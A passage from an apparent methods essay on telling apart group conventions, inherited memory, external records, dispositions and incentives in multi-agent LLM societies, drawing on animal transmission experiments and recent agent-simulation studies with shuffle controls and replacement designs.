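A planted practice can also disappear because it is inconvenient. In a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, summarised by MacNeil and Sherif, the three members of each group each chose a number without communicating, and the numbers had to add up to a target. The first members of each group learned either an easy or a difficult procedure for choosing. By the fourth generation, groups that started with a difficult procedure had replaced it with an easier one. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it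 for all 11 generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

Convenience gave members no reason to prefer their group's easy procedure to another group's, so a tradition could explain why the easy procedures survived. However, the experimenters also told each newcomer which procedure the group used, and those instructions alone could have preserved the easy procedures. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a convention that members pass on from a rule that comes from outside. An AI experimenter who leaves the founders' instruction in the newcomers' prompts would make the same mistake.

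Experiments with guppies avoided this problem. *Fishy culture in a changing world* (Brown and Webster, 2025) describes how researchers trained fish to take one of two routes to food and then gradually replaced them with untrained fish. Three days after the last trained fish had gone, the shoals still strongly preferred the route it had been trained to take. A shoal's preference also persisted when the other route was more efficient, so the fish were not just finding the best path independently.

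### Replacing every fish on a reef

Bluehead wrasse are coral reef fish that mate at the same sites year after year. The biologist Robert Warner watched 22 of these sites for 12 years, and according to Brown and Webster, none fell out of use and no new ones appeared. The fish might inherit a preference for such places, each fish might pick the best spots on the reef for itself, or young fish might learn the sites from older ones.

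Warner (1988) separated these explanations by replacing entire local populations of bluehead wrasse with other bluehead wrasse. The newcomers began to mate at new sites and kept using them. Since the species and the reef were the same, neither inheritance nor habitat was enough to explain the old locations. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary (1990), sites moved only when Warner replaced the whole population, and many unused places had the same physical features as the sites in use.

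The practice disappeared when the fish were replaced, which shows that it depended on the group. If all the fish had inherited the same map of the reef, or had all picked the best spots, the newcomers would have gone to the old sites. The equivalent experiment in an office of AI agents would be to replace all ten writers at once with copies that have empty memories, and to clear the shared folder. If the layout then changes, training and the demands of the job were not enough to produce the old one.

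A partial replacement would have produced a different result, because the remaining fish could have led the newcomers to the old sites. Brown and Webster describe another experiment that shows this in French grunts, which travel between coral and seagrass each day along fixed routes. When researchers moved grunts to new locations where residents were present, the newcomers adopted the local route, though they zigzagged a little. Where the researchers had removed all the residents, the newcomers kept headings similar to those they would have used at home.

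The grunts that kept their old headings also show that newcomers bring habits from elsewhere, which is a weakness of working with wild animals. Warner's wrasse had presumably mated on other reefs, and that experience may have influenced which new sites they chose. Researchers can start an AI agent with an empty memory, which they can't do with a fish.

### Running one world ten times

A researcher can give groups different histories by planting a convention, or by running the same group several times from the same starting point and letting chance make the runs diverge. Features shared across these repeated runs probably come from the members or their situation, while differences come from chance and the history that follows from it.

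In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of fifty agents ten times. All the agents used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but each had its own persona prompt and wrote its own memory. They could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces, and had no assigned goal. Every run began with the same set of personas and memories, so the runs differed only because of randomness in the model's outputs and the timing of the agents' turns.

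In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled into talking with a few. Alisch and colleagues counted a pair as sustained if the two agents were in contact for seven hours in a row. On average, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs became sustained in a run. Across all ten runs, 544 different pairs became sustained at least once, 370 of them in only one run, so which agents paired up depended heavily on the run.

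Still, 23 pairs became sustained in four or more runs. Some overlap between runs is inevitable because some agents have many partners in every run. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the partners within each run while keeping each agent's number of partners the same. The shuffled data contained 12.2 such pairs on average, and fewer than 1 in 400 shuffles matched the real count.

Alisch and colleagues conclude that part of the social structure belongs to the population rather than to a single run. In a substitution test, members would bring this part with them. Suppose an experimenter deleted all fifty agents, started again with fresh copies given the same personas, and saw a familiar pair form. The two new agents would have formed the relationship afresh because they had the same prompts and weights as the old pair, but it would look as if the relationship had survived a complete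 change of members.

The researchers found the excess of recurring pairs only with the original combination of model and personas. They also gave the same personas to Llama 4 Scout and ran that world ten times. No pair became sustained in four or more runs, and only 11 did so in three or more, compared with 21.4 in the shuffled data. Three other sets of personas, with five runs each, showed no excess either. That evidence is weaker, because five runs picked at random from the original ten would not have reliably revealed the effect.

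The other two models they tried produced quite different societies. Gemini 3.8 Flash agents sustained contact with 39 of their 49 possible partners on average, and GLM-4.5-Air agents with 23, so it makes little sense to ask which particular pairs formed. Repeating a run ten times with one model shows how much that lineage's behaviour varies by chance, but not whether the result holds in other lineages.

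### Swapping memories and personas

The same study offers a way to find out where an agent's behaviour is stored. Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world and saved its state at intervals. They then gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. In the opposite swap, they combined the authoritarian persona with each ordinary agent's memory. The agents completed 40 tasks outside the running world, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behaviour.

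Both swaps moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor, the memory swap slightly further than the other. So a substitute that inherits its predecessor's memory is far from neutral, even with a new persona. It may continue a practice because the memory makes it behave like its predecessor, whether or not the other members influence it.

Each of these swaps used the same authoritarian donor, world and model. With twenty recipients, the result doesn't depend on any one of them, but a milder donor might not have as much influence. The donor also wrote its memory under its own persona, choosing what to record and how to describe it, so the memory contains some of its character as well as the group's past. Every agent had the same weights, so the 60% figure doesn't show how far a different model would move.

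The researchers also made swaps inside a running world. They exchanged the memories and conversation histories of Leonard and Jacquelynn, two agents with different regular partners, but left their personas and accounts in place. When the world continued without the swap, Leonard's partner Mary sent 574 messages to his account in a day. After the swap, she sent none to that account and 30 to Jacquelynn's, which now held Leonard's memories.

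This is only one exchange, but it suggests that part of a relationship can move with memory to another agent. The pair might survive if an experimenter replaced Leonard's persona and kept the memory, but end if the experimenter cleared the memory and kept the persona. The result of a substitution test could then depend entirely on whether the experimenter counted the persona or the memory as the member.

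### Coordination and parallel behaviour

Varying a group's past requires several runs. When researchers have only a log of one group's behaviour, shuffled data can help them tell whether its members were coordinating at all or merely doing similar things side by side.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game much like Weick and Gilfillan's. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better when some adjust more than others.

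Riedl arranged the data as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent, and tested for coordination in two ways:

- **Shuffling within rows** mixes up which agent made which guess in each round. The group's total stays the same, but stable roles disappear.
- **Shifting columns in time** moves each agent's guesses earlier or later. Each agent's own pattern survives, but the guesses no longer line up with those the others made in the same round.

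If a measure of coordination is higher in the real data than in nearly all the altered versions, the feature the alteration destroyed probably mattered. Suppose two agents need their guesses to add up to 30. One guesses 10, 20, 10, 20 and the other guesses 20, 10, 20, 10, so they succeed every time. Shifting the second agent's guesses by one round makes the totals alternate between 20 and 40, which shows that success depended on timing. Randomly shuffling the guesses between the two agents within each round leaves every total at 30 but destroys each agent's regular alternation.

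Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three kinds of prompt. Groups with plain prompts showed strong patterns over time, but little sign that agents complemented each other. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between the agents. When the prompt also asked agents to think about what others might do, their differences became complementary and served the group's goal. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly, so these changes would not have been visible from the scores alone.

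These controls can't identify where the coordination came from. Shuffling a log changes the order or ownership of what the agents did, but it can't show what they would have done with a different past. In the example of the two agents, if a developer had written both sequences into the prompts before the agents met, the log and the results of both shuffles would be the same. Two copies that had learned the sequences in training would also pass while ignoring each other.

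A shared signal can cause a similar problem. All of Riedl's agents received the same feedback, so they might have changed their guesses together even if none had adapted to the others. Shifting the columns would disrupt that pattern too. Riedl therefore also compared the groups with baselines that had no coordination between agents, and the baselines did not explain the results. An experimenter could apply the shuffles to groups with different planted conventions to test whether members fit their actions together, then compare the groups to see whether the past affected how they do it.

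### Groups that change without anyone adapting

A group can also come to share a practice because its membership changes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, the study of AI communities mentioned earlier, covered about 179,000 agents over 100 days on Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, and looked closely at 42 of the site's forums. In some forums, posts grew more alike even though the posts of long-standing members did not.

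The study identified two likely ways a forum could develop its own style: attracting agents that already wrote that way and losing some of those that didn't. Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined, compared with 0.34 to a randomly chosen other forum. Agents whose posts were typical of their forum also stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4 for the rest.

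The first of these findings is hard to interpret. A post in a cryptocurrency forum will resemble other posts there because they share a subject. The agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well their first posts fitted in, but profiles are often vague, and the data did not include the system prompts that set agents' interests. Agents could also see the current thread when they wrote. A language model can pick up a style from a page of text before it posts anything, so some of the similarity on arrival may be very fast adaptation. The evidence against slow adaptation by long-standing members is stronger, though still correlational.

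Differences in who stays can have a large effect even when nobody learns anything. Suppose 30% of newcomers to the office lead with the recommendation, and no writer ever changes. Each month, a tenth of the writers with that layout leave, along with a third of the others, because the manager tends to shut down agents whose reports seem unhelpful. New writers fill the gaps. If the layout has a share c of the office, it stops growing when the number of its users arriving equals the number leaving:

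0.3 × (0.1c + (1 − c)/3) = 0.1c.

The solution is c = 0.59. The office's share would rise from 30% to 59%, and an observer could easily conclude that writers were learning a house style.

An experimenter can prevent this by assigning newcomers to groups at random and deciding in advance when each member will leave. The experimenter also has to keep newcomers that fit in badly, because restarting them selects for the practice under test. Where random assignment is impossible, as on a public site, the experimenter can at least measure how much each agent changed by tracking it from before its arrival.

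### Crossing lineage, memory and convention

The experimenter can combine these methods by varying the newcomers' lineage, what they remember and which convention the founders followed. If a layout survives, there are four possible explanations. Newcomers may have a fixed disposition to use it. They may instead follow a convention that members maintain by interacting and remembering what others did. An external record or rule, such as the shared folder or a template, may preserve the layout. Or a shared incentive may lead each writer to it independently.

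In the table, the experimenter replaces all the founders at once and leaves the shared folder in place. Newcomers with an inherited memory receive a founder's memory but not the instruction to use the planted layout. Testing newcomers alone with the same manager shows in advance whether they favour a layout. A disfavoured layout is therefore one that neither training nor the manager's rewards would lead a newcomer to adopt alone. An asterisk marks a prediction shared by at least one other explanation in the same row.

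| Newcomers' lineage | Memory | Planted layout | Fixed disposition | Convention carried by interaction | External record or rule | Shared incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Blank | Favoured | Stays* | Returns by itself* | Stays* | Stays* |
| Same | Inherited | Favoured | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* |
| Same | Blank | Disfavoured | Goes* | Goes* | Stays | Goes* |
| Same | Inherited | Disfavoured | Goes* | Stays* | Stays* | Goes* |
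| Independent | Blank | Favoured | Stays* | Returns by itself* | Stays* | Stays* |
| Independent | Inherited | Favoured | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* | Stays* |
| Independent | Blank | Disfavoured | Goes* | Goes* | Stays, if newcomers follow the record | Goes* |
| Independent | Inherited | Disfavoured | Goes* | Stays, if newcomers can use the memory* | Stays* | Goes* |

The four rows with a favoured layout can't distinguish between any of the explanations. Most simple substitution tests fall into these rows, because a group's existing practice is often one that its own lineage favours. If the experimenter hasn't planted the practice, newcomers from another lineage may be the only ones who disfavour it, and the test then has to use the last two rows. Planting a disfavoured convention lets the experimenter use the informative rows with copies of the same model as well.

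The row with the same lineage, an inherited memory and a disfavoured layout illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the experimenter initially considers the four explanations equally likely. The layout has a 0.8 chance of staying if members carry it through interaction and a 0.9 chance if a record preserves it. The chance is 0.05 if the cause is a disposition, and the same if it is an incentive, to allow for mistakes in the solo test. If the layout stays, the probability of each explanation becomes its chance of producing that result divided by 1.8, the sum of all four chances.

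The last column adds a second experiment with blank memories. In that experiment, a record still has a 0.9 chance of preserving the layout, but each of the others has only a 0.05 chance.

| Explanation | At first | After the layout stays with inherited memories | After it then goes with blank memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disposition | 25% | 3% | 5% |
| Convention carried by interaction | 25% | 44% | 80% |
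| External record or rule | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Shared incentive | 25% | 3% | 5% |

Both experiments were needed. The first nearly rules out disposition and incentive but doesn't distinguish between memory and the folder. The second shows that the folder alone is probably not sufficient. If the layout had also persisted in the second experiment, the probability of a record or rule would have risen to about 95%.

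If a record preserves the layout, the experimenter still has to determine where the record came from. Old reports that the founders wrote are part of the group's history, but a template that the developer supplied is not. Swapping folders between two offices where opposite layouts were planted would help locate the source. If each office then adopts the other's layout, the reports are carrying it. If nothing changes, the rule may be in the prompts or the software.

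A disposition and an incentive predict the same result in every row of the table. Changing what the manager rewards would separate them, because a fixed disposition would not respond. The solo test should also last as long as newcomers spend in the office, so that agents tested alone have time to discover what the manager rewards. Mesoudi and Whiten note that several experiments in which groups improved over generations had no such control, so one person might have made the same progress alone in the same time.

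The predictions for interaction would change if writers left one at a time. A newcomer with a blank memory could then learn the layout from those who remained, as the transplanted grunts learned the local route from residents. An experiment could test this by hiding the folder and replacing writers one at a time in some runs and all at once in others. If the layout persists only when replacement is gradual, it must depend on something that passes between members.

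The contents of an inherited memory are another choice to report. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of people played a coordination game. Both players had to choose the same option to earn anything, but each preferred a different one. Pairs that received advice from their predecessors formed long-lasting conventions, while those that saw only a record of earlier choices and payoffs kept fluctuating. An agent that inherits only a log of events could likewise lose a practice that its predecessor's advice would have preserved.

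In the rows with independent newcomers, the disappearance of the layout is hard to interpret, because these agents may not understand the memory or may give it little weight. Same-lineage newcomers help check this. If copies with inherited memories keep a disfavoured layout and an unrelated model loses it, the memory was enough to sustain the practice in one lineage. The experimenter can then investigate how the other model reads the memory, rather than conclude that the practice was in the founders' weights.

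Each group counts as one observation, however many agents it has, because its members influence each other. Suppose the experimenter plants the cost table in two offices and the summary in two others, and each office keeps the layout planted there. If planting had no effect and two offices were going to end up with each layout anyway, the results would still match the planted layouts perfectly one time in six. With four offices for each layout, that chance falls to one in 70. Adding writers to the original four offices would leave it at one in six.
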